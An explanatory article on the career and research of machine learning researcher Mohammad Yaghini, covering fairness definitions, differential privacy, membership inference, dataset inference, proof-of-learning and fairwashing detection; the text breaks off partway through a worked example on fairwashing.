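# Mohammad Yaghini: career and research on trustworthy machine learning

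## Education and career, from Isfahan to Toronto

Mohammad Yaghini researches trustworthy machine learning, which aims to make models fair, private, robust and open to checking, as well as accurate. A model is a program that has learned from examples to make predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Yaghini studied at Isfahan University of Technology in Iran and at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland. In 2020 he began a doctorate under Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the same city.

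Much of his Toronto work concerns machine learning governance, the rules, checks and responsibilities that hold people who build and use models accountable. He and his co-authors argue that developers must specify and enforce fairness and privacy together, that outsiders can check claims about a model, and that regulation must allow for the differing interests of companies and regulators. His entry in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists no paper that he wrote alone.

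### Isfahan and game theory

Yaghini writes in a short biography, Meta's *Mohammad Yaghini*, that he completed his undergraduate studies under Mohammad Hossein Manshaei in Isfahan's Game Theory and Mechanism Design group. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Mechanism design looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce the outcome the designer wants.

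His first publication came from that group and was not about machine learning. *Energy-Aware Optimization and Mechanism Design for Cellular Device-to-Device Local Area Networks* (2016) examines how to get selfish phone users to share a video stream. Mehdi Naderi Soorki, who had posts at both Isfahan and Virginia Tech, was the lead author, and Yaghini's other co-authors were Manshaei, Walid Saad and Hossein Saidi.

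Suppose many people in one place want the same live video. A base station normally sends it to all of them at once, but only at the speed that the phone with the worst reception can handle. It can instead send the video to one phone, the seed, which passes it to its neighbours over a short-range link. Some neighbours (relays) pass it on, and the rest (sinks) only receive. This can save energy overall, because a phone uses less energy per bit on a faster link. But seeds and relays use their own battery power to help others, and some earlier researchers had assumed that users would be altruistic.

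An example with invented numbers shows why that assumption matters. Over one time slot, a phone uses 10 units of energy to receive from the base station, 2 to receive from a neighbour and 4 to transmit to neighbours. Four phones, all in range of one another, take equal turns as seed. A phone that cooperates is the seed for a quarter of the slot, which uses (10 + 4)/4 = 3.5 units, and a sink for the rest, which uses 1.5. Its total is 5, half of what it would use alone. A phone that refuses to transmit while the others cooperate uses only 4. Each phone therefore uses less energy by refusing, whatever the others do, but if all refuse, each uses 10.

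In a single round, then, universal refusal is the Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing course alone. Naderi Soorki and colleagues relied on repetition to escape it. The phones play again in every slot and nobody knows when the video will end, so the threat of punishment in later slots can make refusal a bad bargain. The base station also chooses how long each phone serves as seed. If ρ_k is phone k's share of the slot, E′_k its energy use inside the network and E_k its energy use outside, the base station solves:

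minimise Σ E′_k, subject to ρ_k ≥ 0, Σ ρ_k = 1 and E′_k ≤ E_k for every k.

Mechanism designers call the last condition, that nobody loses by joining, individual rationality. With the numbers above, it limits each phone's turn as seed to two thirds of the slot. To solve the problem, the base station must first predict which network the phones will form. In the paper's algorithm for this, each phone in turn proposes to the neighbour with the fastest link. A neighbour accepts only if the new link is at least as fast as the one supplying its own video, because otherwise it would have to store video while it waited.

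In simulations, the scheme improved energy efficiency by up to 36% over ordinary broadcasting. This result assumes that the phones report their link quality truthfully, even though they are selfish and might well misreport it to shorten their turns as seed. In Toronto, Yaghini returned to this kind of game with SpecGame, whose players are a model builder (the company or person who trains and releases a model), a fairness regulator and a privacy regulator.

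### Lausanne and Zurich: fairness and privacy

Yaghini next went to EPFL. He was a research assistant there from February 2017 to December 2019, according to the profile *Mohammad Yaghini* on The Org, a website of company charts and professional profiles. The months come only from this profile. It also lists two EPFL master's degrees, in data science and in communication systems, but he mentions only the first in his Meta biography. Its undated entries include a job as a data scientist at the travel company Expedia, where he worked on forecasting models, and hardware design for SarvNet Telecom.

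He worked on fairness and privacy in Lausanne, with different people. The fairness work began with Naman Goel and Boi Faltings, with whom he published a paper on non-discriminatory machine learning in 2018. Researchers in this area often start from demographic parity, which requires equal rates of a given prediction across groups. If a bank's model approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 80 of 200 from group B, the approval rates are 60% and 40%, so the model misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points. The bank could close the gap by approving 120 applicants from group B, or by approving fewer from group A. The measure is easy to compute because it ignores who would repay, but it can be disputed for the same reason.

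The privacy work came from the Security and Privacy Engineering laboratory of Carmela Troncoso, whom Yaghini names as his master's supervisor. With Troncoso and Bogdan Kulynych he studied membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a record was in a model's training data. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has the disease. In 2019 the three released the first version of a study on whether such attacks expose some groups more than others, with Yaghini as first author. When a journal published it in 2022, Kulynych was first author, and Giovanni Cherubin and Michael Veale had joined.

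The usual defence against membership inference is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a training procedure outputs. In practice, engineers cap the influence of each record during training and add random noise, which usually costs some accuracy. Formally, a randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs:

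Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a lower value means more privacy. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. When δ is zero, one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5.

Suppose an attacker wrongly names 1% of outsiders as members of the training data. At ε = 1, the attacker can correctly name at most 2.7% of the real members, which is hardly better than guessing. At ε = 5, the limit rises to about 99%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Real attacks often fall well short of the limit, so a model trained at ε = 5 may still resist them, but without a mathematical guarantee.

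For his master's thesis, Yaghini went to ETH Zurich as a visiting student, and according to The Org the subject was algorithmic fairness. The thesis work contributed to *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-dependent Mathematical Formulations of Fairness*, in which Yaghini, Heidari and Krause (2019) used people's judgments about defendants to build a definition of fairness. In the acknowledgments of a later version, they write that they did some of the work while Yaghini was in Zurich for his master's dissertation and Hoda Heidari was a postdoctoral fellow there, but they do not name a thesis supervisor. Andreas Krause was the senior author at ETH and Yaghini credits Troncoso with supervising the degree, so Krause's group probably hosted the project while Troncoso remained responsible for it at EPFL.

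### Toronto and the CleverHans Lab

According to The Org, Yaghini was a visiting researcher on data privacy at the National University of Singapore from March to September 2020, and was at the Vector Institute from September 2020. The Vector Institute date is consistent with his 2022 Meta biography, in which he calls himself a second-year doctoral student.

Papernot's group, the CleverHans Lab, studies the security and privacy of machine learning. According to the University of Toronto's *Nicolas Papernot*, the group's recent projects include private learning, cryptographic auditing and machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Papernot's work on differentially private learning won awards at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2017 and 2022. The group states a broader purpose in *Our mission*, writing that society "must be able to trust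 and hold to account" machine learning.

Yaghini's first projects there dealt with model extraction, which is copying a model by training another one on its answers. If a company sells online access to an expensive model, a competitor could send it many thousands of questions and train a cheap imitation on the replies, without seeing the original's code or data. Yaghini and his co-authors worked on two ways for an owner to respond: dataset inference, a statistical test of whether a suspect model derives from the owner's training data, and proof-of-learning, a record of a training run that lets a verifier check that someone did the training.

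Papernot is a co-author of all of Yaghini's Toronto papers. The other co-authors change with the subject:

| Subject | First author | Other co-authors | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | Pratyush Maini | none | ICLR 2021 |
| Proof-of-learning | Hengrui Jia | Christopher Choquette-Choo, Natalie Dullerud, Anvith Thudi, Varun Chandrasekaran | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2021 |
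| Survey of machine learning governance | Varun Chandrasekaran | Jia, Thudi, Adelin Travers | Preprint, 2021 |
| Detecting fairwashing | Ali Shahin Shamsabadi | Dullerud, Sierra Wyllie, Ulrich Aïvodji, Aisha Alaagib, Sébastien Gambs | NeurIPS 2022 |
| Weaknesses of proof-of-learning | Congyu Fang | Jia, Thudi, Choquette-Choo, Dullerud, Chandrasekaran | EuroS&P 2023 |
| Attacks on voice identification | Shimaa Ahmed | Yash Wani, Shamsabadi, Ilia Shumailov, Kassem Fawaz | USENIX Security 2023 |
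| Trade-offs between fairness, privacy and accuracy | Yaghini | Patty Liu, Franziska Boenisch | NeurIPS 2023 workshop |
| SpecGame | Yaghini | Liu, Boenisch | NeurIPS 2023 workshop |
| Regulation as a principal-agent problem | Yaghini | Liu, Andrew Magnuson, Dullerud | FAccT 2025 |
| Private training under fairness constraints | Yaghini | Tudor Cebere, Michael Menart, Aurélien Bellet | Preprint, 2025 |
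| Judging whether a classifier suits new data | Angéline Pouget | Stephan Rabanser | ICML 2025 |

Fairwashing means using a misleading explanation to make an unfair model look fair. In a principal-agent problem, one party sets terms for another that has different interests and knows more. Another preprint, led by Adam Dziedzic in 2022, is about detecting unfamiliar inputs, and one led by Haonan Duan in 2024 is about the privacy risks when users put private examples into a language model's prompt.

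Over these years, Yaghini went from middle author on most of the papers about ownership and verification to first author on those about combining fairness with privacy and about regulation. The later papers also draw most directly on what he studied before Toronto. Many of his co-authors were at the CleverHans Lab early in their own careers. The lab has listed Thudi as an undergraduate, Dullerud as a master's student, Chandrasekaran as a visiting doctoral student, and Maini, Boenisch, Shamsabadi and Pouget as research interns.

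Two fellowships supported him during the doctorate. In 2021 he became one of 15 graduate fellows at the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, for a one-year term. In *New cohort of SRI graduate fellows expand research to digital labour, blockchain*, the institute described his subject as model governance, including protecting models as intellectual property and "non-intrusive audits" of them. On 2 February 2022 Meta (2022) named him and Chen Ling of Boston University as its two doctoral fellows in security and privacy. The award is relevant to his later papers because they propose to regulate the kind of system that Meta builds and sells, but it is not evidence that Meta influenced them.

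Apart from his papers, Yaghini's public record consists mainly of short biographies. In the one he wrote as a speaker at a Vector Institute event on the 2022 NeurIPS conference, he added fairwashing to the interests he had listed for Meta and described it as a case in which "explainability is abused to justify unfairness".

It is unclear whether he has finished the doctorate. His undated profile on The Org describes him as a doctoral student but also lists a Toronto PhD among his qualifications. dblp listed no thesis by him on 8 December 2025, but its coverage of doctoral theses is patchy. He published three papers with Papernot in 2025. A student who began in September 2020 would be in their seventh year by December 2026, so he may well have finished by now.

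## Deciding what is fair, and combining fairness with privacy

Before developers can train a fair model, someone has to choose a measure of fairness, and the usual measures conflict. Equalised odds, the main alternative to demographic parity, requires equal error rates across groups. Among people who would repay a loan, the same share of each group should get one, and the same applies among people who would not repay.

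Goel, Yaghini and Faltings (2018), in *Non-Discriminatory Machine Learning through Convex Fairness Criteria*, showed that a useful model cannot satisfy both if the groups' actual outcomes differ. In their sample of offenders from Broward County, Florida, 61% of white people and 49% of black people did not reoffend within two years. Let t be the share of non-reoffenders whom a model labels low risk, and f the share of reoffenders whom it labels low risk. If t and f are the same for both groups, the gap between the groups' low-risk rates is:

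(t − f) × (0.61 − 0.49)

The gap closes only if t = f, and then the predictions carry no information about who will reoffend.

### Who chooses the measure

In the study that grew out of his master's thesis, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari argued that no fairness measure suits every setting and that engineers should not choose one on their own. For example, a court that adopts equalised odds for bail decisions accepts that what defendants deserve depends only on whether they would reoffend, and that what they gain or lose depends only on the prediction. Someone who thinks a defendant's age or family responsibilities should count would disagree.

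Their alternative comes from economic models of equality of opportunity, which separate legitimate from illegitimate causes of inequality. Circumstance (c) covers features that should not affect a person's outcome. Desert (d) is a score for everything that justifies a better or worse outcome. Utility (u) is how much the person gains or loses from the decision. A policy gives equality of opportunity if, for all circumstances c and c′ and every level of desert d:

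F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d)

F is the distribution of utility under the policy, so equally deserving people have the same prospects whatever their circumstances. Equalised odds is the special case in which desert is the true outcome, utility is the prediction and circumstance is group membership. The researchers didn't fix desert, utility and circumstance in advance, but estimated them from people's answers.

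They recruited 90 people (one caption gives 99) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant answered 55 questions about hypothetical defendants based on records from COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in US courts. Five questions were about whether race, gender, age, the seriousness of the charge and prior convictions may affect a decision. In another 25, participants compared two defendants and chose the one who deserved more leniency. In the last 25, they chose the one who would benefit more from the algorithm's decision.

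To turn these choices into weights, the researchers assumed that a participant picks defendant 1 over defendant 2 with probability Φ(w · (x₁ − x₂)). Here x lists a defendant's features and whether he or she will reoffend, w holds the participant's weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average weights for desert were:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Felony charge | −0.46 |
| Will reoffend | −0.41 |
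| Prior convictions | −0.25 |
| Male | −0.19 |
| Under 25 | +0.13 |
| Non-white | +0.11 |

With these weights, someone comparing two otherwise identical defendants would favour the one without a felony charge about 68% of the time, and a woman over a man about 58% of the time. No standard measure accounts for such factors. In a test on COMPAS data, the new measure also spread utility more evenly across groups than existing methods did, but this is weak evidence because the test used the participants' own definition of utility.

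Most participants said at the start that race and gender should not affect decisions, yet on average they gave weight to both when they compared defendants. One participant said they wanted to be lenient towards a non-white defendant because so many people from minorities go to prison. The resulting formula treats race both as a circumstance that should not matter and as part of what a person deserves.

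Lay judgments may also conflict or reflect prejudice. Liberal participants gave being non-white a weight of 0.16, while conservatives gave it 0.01. Participants under 40 gave youth a weight of 0.18, while older participants gave it −0.03, so an average of such views may match no one's view. One participant endorsed using race, claiming that some races are more likely to reoffend. The sample was also unrepresentative of the US population. It was 65% liberal and 4% Hispanic, compared with 33% and 18% nationally.

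Yaghini and colleagues accept much of this. They call the survey a proof of concept, do not recommend crowdsourcing as a way to settle moral dilemmas, and write that a simple majority should not determine a minority's rights. In real use, they would want affected communities, experts and policymakers to deliberate together, perhaps with more weight for people whom past decisions excluded, and with a way to overrule opinions that violate basic rights. This answers the complaint about the sample, but it leaves the hardest choices, who can overrule opinions and how to weigh the groups, to whoever runs the process.

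It is also unclear how much a new formula adds. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause tested which existing measure best matched lay people's choices in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019). Demographic parity, the simplest measure, was the best match in two scenarios, even after the researchers had explained the alternatives. The two results are compatible, since demographic parity could be the best existing measure and still omit things that people care about.

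In their 2018 paper, Goel and colleagues also called the choice of measure a policy matter, but they chose one themselves. They picked demographic parity, partly because biased decisions can distort the data from which later models learn. Their method raises people's predicted chances of a favourable outcome, giving more weight to groups that did worse in the past. It also keeps the model's error within a set margin of an ordinary model's. The optimisation problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

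On the Broward County data, the lower group's rate of favourable predictions rose from about 64% of the higher group's to 90%, and accuracy fell from about 67% to 66%. On census income data, the ratio rose from about 34% to 90%, and accuracy fell from about 85% to 82%. Enforcing a fixed measure thus reduces accuracy only slightly, but the method treats every past difference between groups as bias to correct, and nobody outside the project helped make that choice. In Toronto, Yaghini returned to demographic parity and let regulators decide how strict it should be.

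### Unequal exposure to privacy attacks

Privacy protection can itself be unfair if attacks expose some groups more than others. In *Disparate Vulnerability*, Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues (2019) reported that membership inference can threaten particular groups even when it does no better than guessing across the whole population. In the final version, *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) kept this claim but no longer stood by the preprint's numbers. Their original estimation method had used information about the target model's training data, which biased the results.

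They score vulnerability as V = 2p − 1, where p is the attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in the training data, starting from even odds. V is 0 for guessing at random and 1 for certainty. To show how misleading a biased method can be, they tested a model that ignored its training data and so could not leak it. One published type of attack still appeared to score 4% against a group of 50 records.

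Membership inference can work if and only if the model behaves differently on training records and new ones in a way the attacker can observe. Equal average error is not enough to prevent it, because a model might make small errors on all its training records but, on new ones, large errors for a few people and almost none for the rest. For the best possible attacker, V equals the total variation distance between the two patterns of behaviour, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of observations. The same calculation for a single group gives that group's vulnerability. Small groups tend to be more exposed because the model has fewer examples from which to learn what their members have in common.

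Kulynych and colleagues then trained 200 models of each type on census data and on 50,000 Texas hospital records. These are some of the hospital results, for a task on which guessing would be right about half the time:

| Model | Accuracy | Overall vulnerability | Significant difference between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a simple linear model) | 78.3% | 1.39% | No |
| Neural network with 32 hidden units | 86.4% | 6.62% | Yes |
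| Logistic regression with demographic parity | 76.1% | 1.24% | Yes |
| Private logistic regression, ε = 10 | 71.1% | 0.52% | No |
| Private logistic regression, ε = 1 | 61.8% | 0.05% | No |

A low average vulnerability can hide a disparity between groups. On the census data, a network with eight hidden units had an overall vulnerability of only 0.4%, but the groups still differed significantly. The simplest models showed no clear disparity on either dataset.

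Fairness constraints help only partly. If a model satisfies demographic parity on new data as well as in training, the constraint limits disparities in vulnerability to attackers who look only at the model's predictions. The limit doesn't apply to attackers who can observe the size of its errors. In the hospital data, demographic parity seemed to introduce a disparity that ordinary logistic regression lacked. That result could be due to chance, because its p-value of 0.0078 was just under the 1% cut-off and it was one of 16 such tests across the two datasets.

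Differential privacy protects every group against every attacker by limiting V to at most e^ε − 1. This bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.69, where it passes 1. However, tighter bounds exist, and the private models resisted the attacks even at ε = 10. Differential privacy also reduces accuracy; on the hospital data, logistic regression lost about 7 percentage points at ε = 10 and more than 16 at ε = 1.

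*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models leaked more information about minority groups on every dataset, and differential privacy reliably reduced the risk but could severely damage accuracy for small groups. This is the best evidence of a real conflict between fairness and privacy, because the people who most need the protection may also lose the most accuracy from it.

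### Training for fairness and privacy together

Developers often optimise a model for one goal and then adjust it for the others. In *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that this makes a social choice look like a technical one. They proposed mapping the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no objective can be improved without worsening another, and letting officials or other decision-makers choose a model from it.

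They also showed that the order of the steps matters. Suppose a developer first drops records until the groups are balanced and then trains privately. Adding one person's record can change which other records the developer drops, so that person now influences the model in several ways. For two groups and one such balancing method, the guaranteed privacy budget grows from ε to Kε, where γ is the largest gap allowed between groups and:

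K = 2 + ⌈2γ / (1 − γ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With γ = 0.05, K is 3, so training that would have guaranteed ε = 1 guarantees only ε = 3. The noise that protects privacy can also flip predictions and widen the fairness gap again.

Their method, FairPATE, builds on an earlier one called PATE. In PATE, developers split the sensitive data among many "teacher" models, which vote on the labels of public examples. The developers add noise to the votes and use them to train a "student" model, which is the only model deployed. When the teachers agree strongly, an answer reveals little about any one person's data, so PATE discards examples on which they disagree. FairPATE also discards answers that would push the gap between groups above γ.

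Suppose γ is 0.05, 55 of the 100 answers so far for group A are positive, and half of the answers for everyone else are positive. Another positive answer for group A would bring its rate to 56/101, or 55.4%, so FairPATE discards it. It would accept a negative answer. The check relies only on the noisy vote and public information, so it uses no extra privacy budget.

The student model applies the same filter once deployed, so some people get no answer. In one test, the models predicted gender from photographs, with race as the sensitive attribute. At ε = 3 and γ = 0.05, FairPATE answered 84% of queries. Loosening γ to 0.1 raised this to 89% and improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. With γ tightened to 0.01 and a much looser privacy budget of ε = 8.65, it answered 78%.

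The refusals are a serious limitation because a bank or hospital must still decide about the people for whom it gets no answer, and equal rates among the answered cases do not guarantee equal rates overall. FairPATE was also not always the best method. On coloured images of handwritten digits at ε = 1, it reached 73.8% accuracy, against 88.8% for FairDP-SGD, another method by the same researchers that adds a fairness penalty to ordinary private training. The frontier found in such tests is therefore only the best that the available methods can reach.

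Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, introduced a method that needs neither refusals nor public data. Yaghini and Tudor Cebere contributed equally to this work. The method, RaCO-DP, enforces rate constraints, which limit how often a model makes a given prediction in some parts of the data compared with others. For demographic parity, the constraint for every group z and prediction k is:

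P_k(group z) − P_k(everyone else) ≤ γ

Limits on false negatives and equalised odds fit the same general form. The difficulty is that private training normally caps the influence of each record separately, whereas a rate depends on everyone in a group. RaCO-DP gets round this with a noisy histogram, a table of totals for each group and prediction. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random batch of records and run the current model on it.
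2. For each group and possible prediction, add up the model's predicted probabilities. Each person contributes exactly 1 in total, so a modest amount of random noise can hide any one person's presence.
3. For each record, calculate the change to the model that would reduce its error plus the current penalties for unfairness. The penalties depend on group sizes, which come from the noisy histogram.
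4. Cap each record's contribution, add the contributions together with more noise, and update the model.
5. Calculate the groups' prediction rates from the same histogram. Raise the penalty for each constraint that the model violates, and lower it for each one that the model meets with room to spare.

Suppose in a batch of 1,000 people the model would approve 240 of 400 in group A and 300 of 600 in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. After noise, the histogram might show 242 approvals and 159 refusals for A, and 298 approvals and 301 refusals for B, which gives a gap of 10.6 points. If the limit is 5 points, the penalty rises in proportion to the excess of 5.6 points. Only the histogram in step 2 adds to the privacy loss of ordinary private training, since the later steps reuse it.

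Yaghini and colleagues tested RaCO-DP with logistic regression on census, credit-card and Parkinson's disease data. At any given level of disparity, it was more accurate than earlier private methods and sometimes came close to the accuracy of non-private training. On celebrity photographs, a neural network with 6.4 million parameters reached 90% accuracy at ε = 1 with a 10-point gap between groups, compared with 95% accuracy without privacy. The private model made twice as many errors, though the researchers describe its accuracy as close to that of the non-private one.

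### How much of the trade-off remains

The RaCO-DP paper concludes that "privacy-fairness trade-offs may be less significant than previously believed". This is well supported in the sense that, once a developer has decided to train privately and has plenty of data, demographic parity need not reduce accuracy much further. It also corrects part of the FairPATE paper, which had called the trade-offs "irreconcilable". In that paper, Yaghini and colleagues had turned to public data because measuring fairness on the private data would use up privacy budget. RaCO-DP does measure fairness on the private data, and doing so uses only a small part of the budget.

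The training method may likewise have caused some of the accuracy losses in the 2022 study. In that study, private logistic regression lost about 6 points on the census data at ε = 1, whereas RaCO-DP nearly matched non-private training on data from the same source. The comparison is only suggestive, because Kulynych and colleagues used different software and a stricter form of differential privacy, with δ set to zero.

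Exact equality between groups is still generally impossible under differential privacy, so a regulator has to allow some gap. RaCO-DP performed best with large datasets, small models and short training runs, and Yaghini and colleagues found that privacy reduced performance more in larger models. Their mathematical guarantee also weakens as the smallest group shrinks.

Demographic parity does not measure accuracy within each group, so a model could approve equal shares of two groups and still make far more mistakes about the smaller one. RaCO-DP can also limit error rates and has been tested for this on several datasets, but the main experiments do not cover the very small groups for which the conflict looked worst. One racial group in the Texas hospital data had 133 patients out of 50,000, and it remains unclear whether a private model can serve a group of that size well.

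## Checking claims about how a model was made and how it behaves

A company may claim that it trained a model itself, that a rival copied its model, that its lending decisions are fair, or that the model will work as well for a new customer as it did in testing. Outsiders usually cannot see the training data or the inside of the model. Yaghini and his co-authors argue that outsiders can still check many such claims, because someone in the dispute already has useful evidence. An owner has the original training data, a trainer can keep a record of the training run, and customers know which decisions they received. Some properties, including a model's privacy budget, remain hard to check this way.

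### Testing for copied models

Before 2021, owners who feared model extraction relied mainly on watermarks, unusual answers that they trained into a model and later looked for in a suspected copy. Watermarking requires retraining and reduces accuracy, and a thief can often weaken the mark. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) proposed a test that needs no watermark. They reasoned that any copy must contain something the original learned from its training data, so the owner can test a suspected copy for that knowledge.

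The test relies on decision boundaries, where a classifier's answer changes from one category to another. Training pushes these boundaries away from the training examples but has no such direct effect on examples the model has never seen, so training examples lie further from the boundary on average. The difference is too small to be very informative for any one example, but an owner can average it over many.

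Maini and colleagues proved this for a simple linear model whose data include D features of pure noise. With 50,000 training records and D = 900, a membership inference attacker who examines one record is right about 53% of the time. An owner who compares averages over the whole training set is right with probability:

1 − Φ(−√D / (2√2))

This falls short of certainty by only about 10⁻²⁶. The formula does not contain the number of training records, so a larger dataset makes membership inference harder but does not weaken the owner's test. Real models are less tidy, and for those the test has four steps:

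1. The owner picks some private training images and an equal number of images that the original model never saw.
2. The owner measures how far each image lies from the suspect model's boundaries. With full access, perhaps under a court's supervision, the owner searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. With access to the answers alone, the owner adds more and more random noise until the answer changes, and repeats this 30 times per image.
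3. A small scoring model, which the owner has trained on the original classifier, turns these distances into one score per image.
4. A statistical test compares the average scores of the two sets. The result is either "stolen" or "inconclusive".

Maini and colleagues tested this on four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet) and against six kinds of theft, from imitating a model's answers to taking its training data. Owners could claim theft with more than 99% confidence by revealing 50 training images, and for most kinds of theft, 10 images were enough for 95% confidence. The test was weakest against models that imitated answers on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, they tested only data theft, because model extraction was not yet practical at that scale.

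A confidence of 99% means the test should flag fewer than one in 100 innocent models, not that a flagged model is 99% likely to be stolen. To check for false accusations, Maini and colleagues ran the test on models trained on separate data, and it flagged none of them. However, they reported only one such control for each of three datasets, and none for ImageNet.

*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) later showed, in theory and in experiments, that the test can wrongly flag an independent model if its training data came from the same distribution as the owner's. For example, if two hospitals separately collected similar scans of similar patients, one could appear to have copied the other's model. The paper recommends the test only for owners whose data are clearly unlike anyone else's, and warns that there may be no remedy for other owners. It also found that a thief could evade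 detection at a loss of 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, which further training might recover. False accusations are the more serious problem, because Maini and colleagues designed the test for disputes that could end in court.

Researchers have continued to develop dataset inference, mostly without Yaghini. Maini, Hengrui Jia, Papernot and Adam Dziedzic adapted it to large language models in 2024, and in 2025 a group including Maini and Dziedzic proposed using synthetic data in the test. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) tries to address a practical difficulty with the original design, which needs comparison data known not to have been used to train the model. A positive result from the 2021 version is not enough to prove theft.

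### Records of a training run

Proof-of-learning is a way to check whether someone did the work of training a particular model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed it in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for ownership disputes and for companies that pay contractors to train models. Others have since suggested that a regulator could verify the proofs, for example in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023).

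A neural network usually starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers. Training changes them in many small steps, each of which uses a batch of records. The trainer logs:

- the weights after every k steps
- which records each step used
- a digital fingerprint of those records, so that nobody can swap them later
- the training settings, such as the size of the steps

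The trainer encrypts and signs this log, and can add a timestamp or publish it in a public ledger. In a dispute, the verifier first checks that the starting weights look random or come from an earlier model with its own proof. The verifier then loads one set of logged weights, W_t, and repeats the next k steps with the same records and settings to get W′_{t+k}. These steps pass if:

d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ

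Here d is the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is the tolerance.

The verifier needs a tolerance because computer chips and their software introduce tiny random differences that build up over a long training run. Jia and colleagues repeated the whole training run of a small image classifier with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The distance between the new and original weights was about 96% of the distance between unrelated models. Over a single step, it was about 0.1%. Software settings that make calculations more repeatable reduced the 96% to 57%, but they slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and did not help a larger network. The tolerance must therefore exceed the error of an honest rerun over k steps but stay well below the distance between unrelated models.

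Checking every step would take as much computation as training, so the verifier checks only the Q largest updates in each pass through the data. In these experiments, training took 200 passes of 390 steps. If k = 12 and Q = 5, the verifier repeats 60 of every 390 steps, or about 15%. The trainer must store 6,500 sets of weights, which take up about 7 gigabytes for a network with 270,000 weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, each set would take up 200 gigabytes even at reduced precision.

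Saving the weights once per pass, as many developers already do, avoids the extra storage. But the verifier would then have to repeat the whole run to check even one update per pass. The verifier also needs the training records for every step it repeats. Because the batches change with each pass, a verifier using k = 12 and Q = 5 would eventually see almost the entire dataset.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as honest training, but they relied on experiments and a conjecture. Another team published a counterexample later in 2021. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues found that this counterexample worked only under settings that a verifier could easily change. They then showed that the scheme had deeper weaknesses by producing false proofs with far less work than the other team had needed.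 One kind passed even when the verifier repeated every logged step. All seven people who wrote the original paper, including Yaghini, also co-wrote this one.

Fang and colleagues traced the problem to three assumptions:

| Assumption in the 2021 scheme | What they found | What a secure version needs |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed tolerance works for every step | False. Random differences vary during training and between machines, so a tolerance that accepts all honest work can also accept false work | A tolerance that adapts to each step and is provably tight enough |
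| Checking a few steps is as good as checking all of them | False for the rule of checking the largest updates | A way to choose steps whose validity guarantees the rest |
| Knowing the final weights does not make a valid proof cheaper to produce | Unproved, though they found no practical way to exploit it | New theory about how neural networks learn, or protection from cryptography |

A tolerance that grows and shrinks with each update blocked every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not rule out new attacks because formally proving the scheme's robustness was "not currently possible". They also recommended that trainers commit to their data cryptographically before any dispute, which fixes the data without making them public.

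In July 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed secure and scalable proof-of-learning as unsolved, and it is unclear whether anyone has solved it since. A log with a reliable early timestamp could support an honest owner's case, but the 2021 checks would not stop a skilled forger. Even a secure proof would cover only one exact set of weights, so an owner who suspects that a rival has trained an imitation would still need something like dataset inference.

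### Misleading explanations

Fairwashing became a research subject with *Fairwashing* (2019), which showed how a company could use an explanation to hide discrimination. If customers suspect that a bank's complex model is biased and an auditor demands an explanation, the bank can supply a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the complex one. Many simple models may imitate it about equally well, so the bank can pick one that looks fair. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such an explanation can also justify unfair decisions about people whose data the company did not use to build the explanation. They expected fairwashing to be difficult to detect in practice.

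In 2022 Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, introduced the first method for detecting fairwashed explanations of this kind. FRAUD-Detect compares how well the explanation matches the real decisions in each group. Suppose the bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. These are two possible explanations, with invented numbers:

| | Honest: men | Honest: women | Misleading: men | Misleading: women |
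|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation approves, among people the model approved | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Explanation approves, among people the model refused | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Total approvals in the explanation | 58 | 42 | 50 | 50 |

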